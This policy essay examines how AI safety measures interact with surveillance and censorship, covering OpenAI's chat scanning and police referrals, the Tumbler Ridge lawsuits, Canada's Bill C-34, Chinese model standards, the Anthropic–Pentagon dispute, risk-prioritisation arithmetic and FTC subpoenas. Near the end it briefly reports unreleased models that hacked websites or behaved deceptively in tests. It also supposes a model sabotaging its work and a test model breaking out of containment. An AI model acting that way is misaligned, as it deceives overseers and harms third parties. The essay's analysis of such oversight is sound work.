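AI safety measures can increase surveillance. A company that wants to stop people from planning violence with its chatbot has to examine what users type, and a company that wants to keep teenagers or criminals away from a model has to find out who its users are. Safety rules can also impose censorship, most plainly in China, where the government's definition of a safe model includes conformity with its politics. But a developer's rules can also limit surveillance, and in early 2026 the US Department of Defense punished Anthropic for refusing to drop one such rule.

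### From a chat to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles signs of violence in ChatGPT:

1. Software scans conversations and account activity for signs that someone is breaking the rules or planning harm.
2. Trained reviewers read what the software has flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour.
3. The reviewers dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation.
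4. Investigators rate the risk against set criteria, and consult mental health experts on difficult cases.
5. If they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police. The user need not have named a target, a weapon or a date.

Police can also request user data, but they face a stricter test than OpenAI does when it refers someone on its own initiative, which only its staff check. Under a policy that took effect in January, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only with valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one.

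OpenAI now makes more referrals to law enforcement than it receives government requests for chat content. Its *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 such requests in the first half of 2026. The company made more than 200 referrals in the following three months, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI did not publish how many referrals led to charges or how many were mistaken.

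In one case described in a news report, OpenAI told the FBI about a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The FBI told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before a court released him in August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved the child's life, but a court needs the replies because they could show whether the man was planning a crime, writing a story or following the chatbot's lead.

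### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had much less reason to refer people before 10 February 2026. That day Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). About 25 other people were injured (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026).

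The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's software had flagged her account in June 2025 over messages that included scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed it and some wanted to contact Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to the law firm Edelson's summary of the Journal's reporting, *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI banned the account. It later said it had not identified credible or imminent planning, the Lethbridge Herald (2026) reported.

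Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI found it only after police had named her, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the family's home over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. A call from OpenAI might have given them a reason to go back. Surveillance had worked as intended on the first account, at least, since the software noticed her and people read the messages. More scanning would not have helped, though a lower threshold for calling the police might have.

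The parents of a girl critically wounded in the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI in March (The Associated Press, 2026). In April, other families added the claim that ChatGPT was a defective product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in a letter for not alerting the police (quoted by Michigan Public). Thirty more plaintiffs, including teachers and students, sued in September. British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province then filed its own suit, bringing the total in an American federal court to 38 (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the earlier lawsuits (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

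If the plaintiffs win, chatbot companies will face the same one-sided incentive that platforms faced under Germany's NetzDG. Failing to report a user who goes on to kill could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars, while mistakenly reporting a harmless user costs it very little, because someone questioned by the police over a short story, for example, seldom has a claim worth suing over. A cautious company would therefore report people it does not really believe are dangerous.

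### What Canada did next

Canadian ministers got OpenAI to change its threshold without passing a law. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned the company's executives in February and complained that they had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). The justice minister said the government might tighten the law if OpenAI did not change its protocols, the business news site The Logic reported. OpenAI revised its criteria and has said it would report the same activity today.

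American courts examine this kind of official pressure in speech cases, although here the ministers wanted more reporting rather than more deletion. They applied the pressure openly, which is better than applying it in a private call. Still, no legislature had voted on when a company should report a private conversation to the police.

In October OpenAI also announced limits on what ChatGPT will discuss. All users will get less detail about past mass attacks, and users OpenAI believes are under 18 will no longer get practical information about weapons, even if they show no violent intent. ChatGPT will also be able to end conversations with people who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the accounts of those who have several such conversations, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). These limits could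 affect a crime novelist or a historian of school shootings. The information is lawful, and OpenAI itself decided to withhold it, although it did so after months of pressure from officials and plaintiffs.

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June. According to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), the bill would require chatbot services to interrupt a conversation immediately if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. A company that broke the rules could face a penalty of C$10 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and more for the most serious offences.

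The bill would have a new Digital Safety Commission issue guidelines on when services should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, rather than set a fixed rule itself (Government of Canada, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*). Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, warned in February that a legal threshold would probably not differ much from the one OpenAI said it already used. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but thought it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*).

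The government also says that the bill would not oblige services to monitor everything proactively. That assurance is weaker for chatbots, because a service cannot interrupt people who express violent intentions unless it checks every message for such intentions. The chatbot has to process each message anyway to answer it, so it could make this check without storing a report or showing the conversation to anyone. Companies and the Commission would decide whether to do it that way.

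To protect privacy, the bill excludes private messages between people, but it covers conversations with chatbots, which The Logic described as much more intimate than the public posts that earlier versions mainly covered. The best defence of this distinction is that the company runs the chatbot and is responsible for what it tells a user who talks about killing someone. That justifies rules on the chatbot's answers, but it is a weaker argument for sending the user's messages to the police.

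By early December the bill was before a House of Commons committee, where the minister responsible, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge in its favour. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to the bill.

### False alarms among a billion users

Scanning chats for violence has the same statistical problem as scanning faces in London, because very few people plan a murder in any given week. OpenAI reported in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September that it has 1.2 billion weekly users. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 120 of those users are planning violence, and that the software detects 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of everyone else. Suppose human reviewers then clear 99 per cent of the innocent users flagged and mistakenly clear 10 per cent of the dangerous ones.

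| Stage | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weekly users | 120 | about 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by software | 108 | about 120,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Kept after human review | 97 | about 1,200 | 1 in 13 |

Reviewers make it much more likely that a reported person is guilty, but to do so they must read the private conversations of 120,000 innocent people every week. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 full-time reviewers. If the company then reported everyone the reviewers had not cleared, 12 out of every 13 people reported would still be innocent.

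OpenAI actually makes just over 200 referrals a quarter, or about 15 a week, so either its process must be far more selective than this one or its software must flag far fewer people. OpenAI may also be missing more of the dangerous people. The company could clarify this by publishing how many conversations its staff read and how the referrals turned out. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but Rijo notes that it has not committed to including either piece of information.

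People can also censor themselves when they know someone may be reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell just after the 2013 revelations about US internet surveillance, although reading them was still legal. A person with violent thoughts who stops mentioning them to a chatbot may be no less dangerous, and the chatbot will not show them a crisis line number.

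### Proving age and identity

OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar, and she came back under another account. One way to prevent this is to check every user's identity. Identity checks also let a company give a risky model only to people it trusts. Since 2025 OpenAI has required some software developers to show government ID before using its most advanced models, and in 2026 it began verifying people who want fewer restrictions for cybersecurity work. The Fable 5 directive in June gave companies another reason to check identities, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and had to shut the model off for everyone.

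Ordinary users are more often checked for age. In January 2026 OpenAI started estimating whether ChatGPT users are under 18 from signs such as the hours when they are active. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets the teenage version until they send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. From this autumn, that version leaves out practical information about weapons. As with Britain's Online Safety Act, some adults will have to choose between lawful material and their privacy.

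The harm from a leak depends on who keeps the documents and for how long. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents through a contractor. Many of those users had sent the documents to appeal a decision about their age. Bill C-34 would require companies to destroy such data once a check is complete. The rule is sensible, but the Discord case suggests that the law also needs a deadline for appeals. Without one, a company could keep a passport photo for months because the check is still officially open.

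A government or bank that already knows someone's age could instead issue a digital proof that the person is over 18. The user shows the website only this proof. The European Commission has been testing an app that works this way since 2025. If its designers get the cryptography right, the website doesn't learn the user's name, and the issuer doesn't learn which website the user visited. However, such a proof can't help a website recognise a banned user who returns, because that requires a lasting identifier.

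In Canada, *Mark Carney's Plan to Check Ages of Social Media Users* (LeBrun, 2026) reported warnings from advocacy groups that age checks could cause "significant harms" to vulnerable communities. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, asked MPs to rethink the checks and make the new Commission more independent (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Some MPs admitted in the October debates that they had doubts about compulsory age verification, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Whether the measures increase or limit surveillance and censorship will depend largely on regulations that have not yet been written.

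### Political content as a safety risk in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, forbid services offered to the public from generating violent or obscene material, ethnic hatred and discrimination. Most of these prohibitions would be familiar to a Canadian legislator. The same list also forbids content that incites people to subvert the state, harms national unity or damages the country's image, and services must uphold "core socialist values".

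A technical standard from February 2024, which the government made a national standard the following year, sets a test for this and lists 31 safety risks. A developer must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. The developer must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including China's political system, history and heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. The second requirement prevents a developer from passing the test by blocking every question about China, so the model has to discuss politics and give acceptable answers.

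In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's model refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while the OpenAI and Meta models refused fewer than 3 per cent. Chinese models learn partly from an internet that is already censored, which could explain some of the gap. But they also refused more often than the American models in English, where they had plenty of uncensored text to learn from, so the developers' choices probably matter too. The tested models are now old, and the percentages may have changed.

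Chinese services that generate text or images must also verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or identity card. If a provider finds someone using its model for illegal activity, it must act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities. OpenAI follows much the same sequence of detecting, reviewing and reporting. The Chinese system is much more dangerous because the law behind it treats some political speech as a crime and users have no independent court to turn to. A democracy that builds the same kind of system for murder threats is relying on future governments not to expand what it covers.

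The American company OpenAI has also exposed Chinese censorship by monitoring its users. In February, it reported that ChatGPT had refused to help someone linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user had also asked for help with status reports on other covert operations, and OpenAI concluded from these that Chinese police were running a large, sustained effort to suppress dissent, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The refusal did little to limit censorship, since the user could try another model. The disclosure probably did more, but OpenAI could make it only because it examines what its users write.

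### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and the military came to use its Claude models on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that condition.

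Officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was already illegal, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out. They had a point about suppliers, because voters cannot remove Anthropic's chief executive as they can a government.

Amodei replied that the law allows more than people think, because agencies can buy Americans' data without a warrant and use AI to combine it. This resembles the sheriff's search for protesters, but on a national scale. The two sides could therefore agree that illegal surveillance was wrong and still disagree about whether the Pentagon should be free to buy and combine data this way.

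Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term saying that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The wording of that term is close to what Anthropic had wanted.

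Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's directive and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington left the other version in force while it considered the case, which is why reports about the designation conflict.

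Neither ruling decided whether the Pentagon may use AI to analyse purchased data about Americans. The lawsuits were about how the government had treated a supplier, and nobody under surveillance was a party to them.

### Why a contract protects people less than a law

A contract binds only the parties that sign it. When Anthropic would not change its terms, the Pentagon had another supplier by the end of the day. A statute against analysing purchased data would have covered every supplier and any software the Pentagon wrote itself.

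The people whom a surveillance clause protects usually cannot enforce it. If an agency broke OpenAI's clause, an American whose movements it had tracked could not sue under the contract and would probably never find out. OpenAI could object, but only if it noticed the breach on a classified network and was willing to fight one of its largest potential customers. The word "intentionally" would also give the department a defence if its analysts had collected Americans' data while looking for foreigners. Congress could instead give individuals a right to sue, require independent inspections and keep unlawfully gathered evidence out of court.

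Companies' promises about private chats have the same weakness. In a November interview for CIVICUS's *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), the researcher Caio Machado pointed out that OpenAI can change its reporting threshold again at any time, and that no independent body can review its individual decisions. British Columbia obtained the Tumbler Ridge chat logs only by going to court, and OpenAI is contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

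Statutes can fail too, as the FBI's improper searches under Section 702 showed. Anthropic's refusal had a clear advantage over relying on a law, since the company's terms were the only written barrier to analysing purchased data. The dispute over those terms made the lack of a law front-page news.

### Designs that reduce the conflict

Companies and legislators can prevent some violence without reporting many more people to the police. Bill C-34's interruption rule is a good start, because it connects a person in crisis with a human being while the conversation stays private. The police need to hear only about the much smaller number who pose an immediate danger to someone else.

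Some evidence supports keeping that group small. For decades, American states have tried different laws on when therapists must warn people whom a patient threatens. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared states over time and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. He attributes the increase to some patients no longer confiding in therapists, or some therapists avoiding dangerous patients. States that adopted the duty may have differed in other ways, and chatbots differ from therapists, so the 5 per cent estimate should not be applied to ChatGPT. But the study is a serious reason not to assume that more reporting means fewer deaths.

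Machado would write the threshold into law, require human review, and bring in professional threat assessors for ambiguous cases. Under his proposal, users would also be told when a company may share their conversations, and people it wrongly flags would have a remedy. He notes that some hate-speech detectors disproportionately flag African American English, so companies should test threat-detection software for the same bias.

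OpenAI could also include less in a referral. It could give police only the threatening exchange, with ChatGPT's replies, and enough information to find the user, so that police would need a warrant for the rest of the account. This would slow an investigation slightly but need not seriously hinder it, since OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 legal demands for content it received in the second half of 2025. American law on child abuse images is a model for another limit. It requires companies to report the images they find but not to search for them. OpenAI made 126,597 reports under that rule in the first half of 2026, so a law can produce many leads without requiring companies to scan.

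Deleting data quickly protects people from unplanned uses of it. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered it to keep them, and for more than four months the company stored conversations that users with no connection to the newspaper's claim thought they had deleted. A court can override a deletion policy, but it cannot order a company to produce what has already been erased. A company that monitors conversations for safety could delete a flagged conversation soon after a reviewer clears it and keep only a count of these false alarms, which outsiders need to work out how often the system is wrong.

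## How to set priorities between existing harms and future risks

The prediction that regulators will fail on AI because they failed on privacy holds only if the causes of the earlier failures will also affect AI rules. Four causes recur in failures to regulate speech and privacy: foreign defendants, too little money, vague mandates and exemptions for the state. These apply to rules on frontier AI to very different degrees.

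European regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview because it has no assets in Europe, and Ofcom has the same problem with small foreign sites. California can collect fines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more easily because all three have their headquarters in the state. These companies do too much business in Europe to ignore a fine from the European AI Office, but they could delay payment with appeals, as other companies have in Ireland. A foreign developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, and sells nothing in the regulator's country, could leave fines unpaid, much as Clearview has.

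An agency enforcing frontier AI laws needs fewer inspectors than Ofcom, because those laws apply to a few large developers, while Ofcom has to supervise everything from the biggest platforms to hobby forums. But the agency needs people who can test the most capable models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a government can. The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest developer that has to publish a safety plan, while European data protection law allows fines of up to 4 per cent.

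Narrow frontier laws mostly avoid vague mandates. California's definition of a catastrophe, for example, includes numbers of casualties and dollars of damage. A general duty of care, or a power to judge a model's "alignment", would reintroduce vagueness. A precise AI law also does little good if officials can bypass it with a vaguer law, as they did when they used export controls against Fable 5.

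The American and European frontier AI laws repeat almost all the exemptions that privacy laws give the state. They will therefore probably do as little about a government's own misuse of AI as privacy laws have done about state surveillance. They can still deal with a company that fails to contain its models.

Overreach, such as the pressure on Apple to remove Eyes Up, is a better argument against a new regulatory power than neglect, such as the long investigations into Grok. Using a safety rule to punish a critic or suppress lawful speech leaves people worse off than before, while neglecting the rule leaves them roughly where they would have been without it, though perhaps falsely reassured.

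Regulators have sometimes succeeded, too. Within days, Ireland's data protection authority got X to suspend its use of Europeans' posts for AI training. The FTC made Rite Aid delete its face data. Both regulators made a specific demand of a company with business to lose in their own territory. A state that tells a Californian developer to fix a containment failure would be in a similar position.

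### When inconsistency matters

A government looks hypocritical if it forbids AI companies to help make bioweapons while its own agencies buy people's location data, but that doesn't make the bioweapons rule wrong. If a city inspects lifts carefully but never checks fire escapes, its residents should demand that it check the fire escapes too. They would gain nothing if it stopped inspecting lifts to be consistent.

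Inconsistency is a more serious objection when officials apply the same rule differently to similar companies. If a regulator suspends one developer's model but leaves an equally dangerous rival on sale, either the danger was not the real reason for the suspension or the regulator has left the public exposed. This is why the comparison between Fable 5 and other models mattered so much in June. The contrast between AI safety and surveillance policy is weaker evidence of bad faith, because different officials often run the two under different laws.

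### Comparing expected losses

Anyone who wants to compare the two kinds of programme needs a common measure. The usual one is expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. The philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a medical example. If a model gives wrong advice 1 per cent of the time and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. (That assumes every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim, so the real cost would be much lower.)

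By this measure, two programmes that cost the same do equal good when:

reduction in probability × size of the loss = number of harms averted × value of averting each one

Suppose an agency could spend its budget either on checking automated benefit decisions or on testing AI models for their ability to help make bioweapons. The checks would stop 10,000 people from wrongly losing payments, a loss that would cost each of them $20,000 on average, so the checks would be worth $200 million. The tests are meant to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people. At $10 million per death, a little less than American agencies typically use when they assess safety rules, the disaster would cost $10 trillion.

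Dividing $200 million by $10 trillion gives 0.002 percentage points, or 1 in 50,000. The testing is the better use of the money if it reduces the chance of the disaster by more than that. The table shows how the answer changes with the inputs.

| Change to the example | Value of the benefits programme | Size of the disaster | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $10 trillion | 0.002 |
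| Each harm costs $300,000, as much as Detroit paid Robert Williams | $3 billion | $10 trillion | 0.03 |
| The programme averts only 1,000 harms | $20 million | $10 trillion | 0.0002 |
| The disaster is ten times smaller | $200 million | $1 trillion | 0.02 |
| The disaster is ten times larger | $200 million | $100 trillion | 0.0002 |

Combining the inputs that most favour each side, none of which is absurd, gives answers of 0.00002 and 0.3 percentage points, a 15,000-fold difference.

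Whether a programme can achieve the required reduction depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with. If the chance was 1 per cent, the testing needs to remove only one part in 500 of the risk. If it was 0.01 per cent, the testing has to remove a fifth. If it was 0.001 per cent, even a programme that eliminated the risk would do less good than checking benefit decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment may be zero. If it is, no safety programme aimed at it could be worthwhile, however large the potential loss.

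Researchers cannot tell from experience whether the testing programme cuts the chance of disaster per decade from 1 per cent to 0.998 per cent, because they would need records from about 200 million decades with the programme and as many without it. They have to rely on judgement, and Kasirzadeh warns that data on unprecedented risks is scarce and unreliable. The programme may even increase the risk, for example if a badly designed rule drives developers to hide dangerous results.

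The benefits programme's effects are also uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. But the agency could try it in some offices first and compare their error rates with those of the other offices.

The formula is therefore a poor way to set a budget, but a fairly good way to find out why two people disagree. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.001 per cent will keep arguing about priorities until they notice that difference. Supporters of a programme can also abuse the formula by assuming a loss large enough to justify spending any amount on an imperceptible reduction in risk. They should have to explain step by step how the programme would prevent the disaster, and say what share of the possible routes to it the programme would block.

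### Rights and the next dollar

Adding up harms and benefits allows a large enough benefit elsewhere to outweigh a wrongful arrest, but most legal systems don't work that way. A court would not refuse Williams compensation because the city could save lives by spending the money on vaccines instead.

This is a good objection to using expected loss to decide whether to provide remedies. It is less useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing the next wrongful arrest, or how many investigators a data protection authority should employ. Governments cannot afford to prevent every violation of rights, so they have to choose. A reasonable approach is to pay what the state owes to people it has wronged, set a minimum standard of enforcement, and use expected loss only to allocate the money that remains.

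The other objection is that the calculation should compare what the next dollar would achieve on each problem, rather than how big the problems are. Suppose the first $10 million spent on testing models for biological risks would reduce the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by 0.01 percentage points, because nobody had done such tests before. That reduction is worth $1 billion. The next $10 million, spent on similar tests, would reduce the chance by only 0.001 points, worth $100 million. If the benefits programme also costs $10 million and is worth $200 million, the agency should start the testing, then fund the benefits programme, and only then expand the testing. Even someone who thinks catastrophe is by far the bigger problem should agree with that order.

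Some of the best measures cost very little. Detroit's rule against arresting someone based only on a facial recognition search, for example, requires police to do work they should have done anyway. A government can easily afford both such a rule and an AI testing laboratory, so it doesn't have to choose between them. Legislators' time is harder to expand, so one concern is most likely to displace the other on the legislative agenda.

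### Harms that add up to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh thinks it is a mistake to separate existing harms from catastrophe. She calls the usual view of AI catastrophe the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligent AI causes a sudden disaster. In a well-known thought experiment, someone tells such an AI to make paperclips, and it takes over the world's resources to make as many as possible. Her alternative is the "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller harms gradually weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, since no single emission does much damage.

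She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers routinely break into household devices. Governments watch their citizens closely, and when people resist the surveillance, governments increase it. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

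A distrustful society would plausibly cope badly with a long blackout. But an enormous cyberattack sets off the collapse, and that is one of the risks that frontier laws already address. The scenario therefore supports those laws as well as action on surveillance. It is also hard to tell how much surveillance contributes, since the grids would have failed whether or not the police had been buying location data.

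Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but societies recovered, so it is weak evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still have to test her hypothesis with simulations and find ways to detect when accumulated harms are becoming dangerous.

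If she is right, the benefits programme in the example could also reduce the chance of the $10 trillion disaster by preserving trust in government. If it reduced that chance by 0.001 percentage points, it would be worth another $100 million, and the bioweapons testing would have to reduce the chance by 0.003 points to match it. This extra benefit is at least as hard to estimate as the other figures, and an advocate for almost any cause could claim one. Kasirzadeh says that not every social harm contributes to existential risk.

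Her practical proposal doesn't depend on these estimates. She wants central oversight of the most advanced AI, along with separate bodies that monitor harms in each sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. Europe's AI Office and national authorities are the beginnings of such an arrangement, but intelligence agencies are mostly outside it.

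### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

Companies routinely manage unlikely disasters and everyday problems at the same time. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) recommend that people arguing about AI use companies' methods. One is a risk matrix, a chart that places each risk by its likelihood and impact. They tentatively put human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. Its effort should be proportionate to the risk, and its responses should fit together.

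Sætra and Danaher compare the problem to that of a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its whole business may be unsustainable. Sensible managers would work on both. A government could do the same, though it has no single management team, and the people who suffer from its choices cannot leave as easily as a company's customers can. They also call transferring risk a nice option for corporations but not for society. For example, a developer that escapes liability for its model's mistakes has transferred the risk to everyone else.

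A matrix helps keep both kinds of risk in view, but it is even less precise than the break-even formula. A "low" likelihood could mean 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent, and that difference determined the result of the earlier example. Some people also reject the exercise. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that choosing which risks to put on the matrix is political, and they doubt that critics such as Bender and Gebru would work with people worried about extinction to fill one in.

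People who disagree about whether existing harms or future risks should come first might still vote for the same law. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea for cases where people support the same decision for different reasons. One legislator may want independent audits because hiring software discriminates, and another because a model might help terrorists. They can pass an audit law without settling which danger is greater. Surveillance is one of the four policy areas where Stix and Maas see room for such cooperation.

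They also warn that the agreement may be brittle, only a stopgap, or too vague to guide anyone. The audit law shows how these weaknesses can combine. If it just requires "appropriate audits", the two legislators will be happy until the auditor has money for only one test, and then they will have to argue about which one to run. They would do better to write both tests into the law and fund them separately.

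Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reach a similar position from their study of AI research. They want the safety and ethics camps to work together on specific shared problems without having to merge or adopt each other's values. They also warn that problems involving both camps' subjects may get no attention if each camp keeps to its own.

### Measures that serve both aims

AlgorithmWatch is on the side that stresses existing harms, but in its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) write that the group takes short-, mid- and long-term risks seriously. They want the debate to concentrate on accountability. Several accountability measures could help with both existing harms and future risks, though none helps equally with both.

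The first is a public register of the AI systems that governments use, which most countries do not require. If the hypothetical sheriff had to register the search tool, a local reporter could ask what data it used and why. A register would also help in an emergency. If researchers found that a widely used model was sabotaging its work, officials could quickly look up which state-run hospitals and power companies depended on it. But a register that exempts police and intelligence agencies would leave out the uses that matter most for surveillance.

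Incident reporting has become more common since the summer. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that in October a new White House body, the Super Intelligence Force, announced that all AI companies must immediately report and fix incidents. Congress has not made this duty law, so a later administration could easily drop it. The state laws are more durable but cover only very severe events. A single reporting office could also accept reports of wrongful arrests and leaks of personal data, with a separate team for each kind of report so that thousands of smaller cases do not bury an urgent one. The reports should leave out users' names and private conversations wherever possible, so that a safety measure does not again become a source of surveillance.

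Independent auditors need different tests for each kind of harm, but they all need the same legal protections: access to the system, a source of income that the company can't cut off, and the right to publish their results. A legislature could create those protections once and let specialists do the testing.

Redress is the most valuable of these measures for people already harmed, but the least useful against a catastrophe. It can still improve safety, because lawsuits can force companies to produce documents, as British Columbia's did with the Tumbler Ridge chat logs. A case about one person's injury may therefore reveal a flaw that could later hurt many more people, unless the company can settle on condition that the evidence stays secret.

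### The FTC's subpoenas

Governments can also use laws they already have. Stix and Maas call existing rules second-best tools, and the Federal Trade Commission is now using one of them, consumer protection law, to investigate frontier developers. In October 2026 a spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun in the summer. It became public on 30 September, one day after technology leaders signed the voluntary accord at the White House, as Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*.

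The FTC's subpoenas are each more than 50 pages long. Curi reports that the agency wants documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The investigation follows a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. The FTC is therefore investigating both a frontier risk and an everyday one without a new AI law.

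Under the law the FTC enforces, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. If a company advertised that it kept its test models isolated, and one of them then broke into another firm's computers, the advertisement might be deceptive. If the break-in exposed data about that firm's customers, the company's poor containment might also be unfair. Because the law covers likely injury, the agency does not always have to wait for the injury to happen.

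This power has large gaps when used as a safety law. A developer that promises nothing about containment hasn't deceived anyone, and an incident that injures no consumers may be outside the FTC's authority. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first violation of the general rule. It normally obtains an order, as it did with Rite Aid, and seeks fines if the company violates that order. The FTC also has no power over a federal agency that uses AI for surveillance.

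The FTC can also be slow. In 2025 it used a different power to demand information for a study of chatbots, and Claims Journal (2025) noted that such studies can take years. State officials can also act. Several states subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 over user safety, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026). On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued the company for allegedly misleading people, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

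Enforcement under an old law can also be abused for political ends. The FTC proposed to police the "suppression of accuracy" in AI answers, and its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation is not clearly independent of the White House. On 26 October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Curi (2026) wrote in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that this appeared to confirm Anthropic's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny. The company also said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

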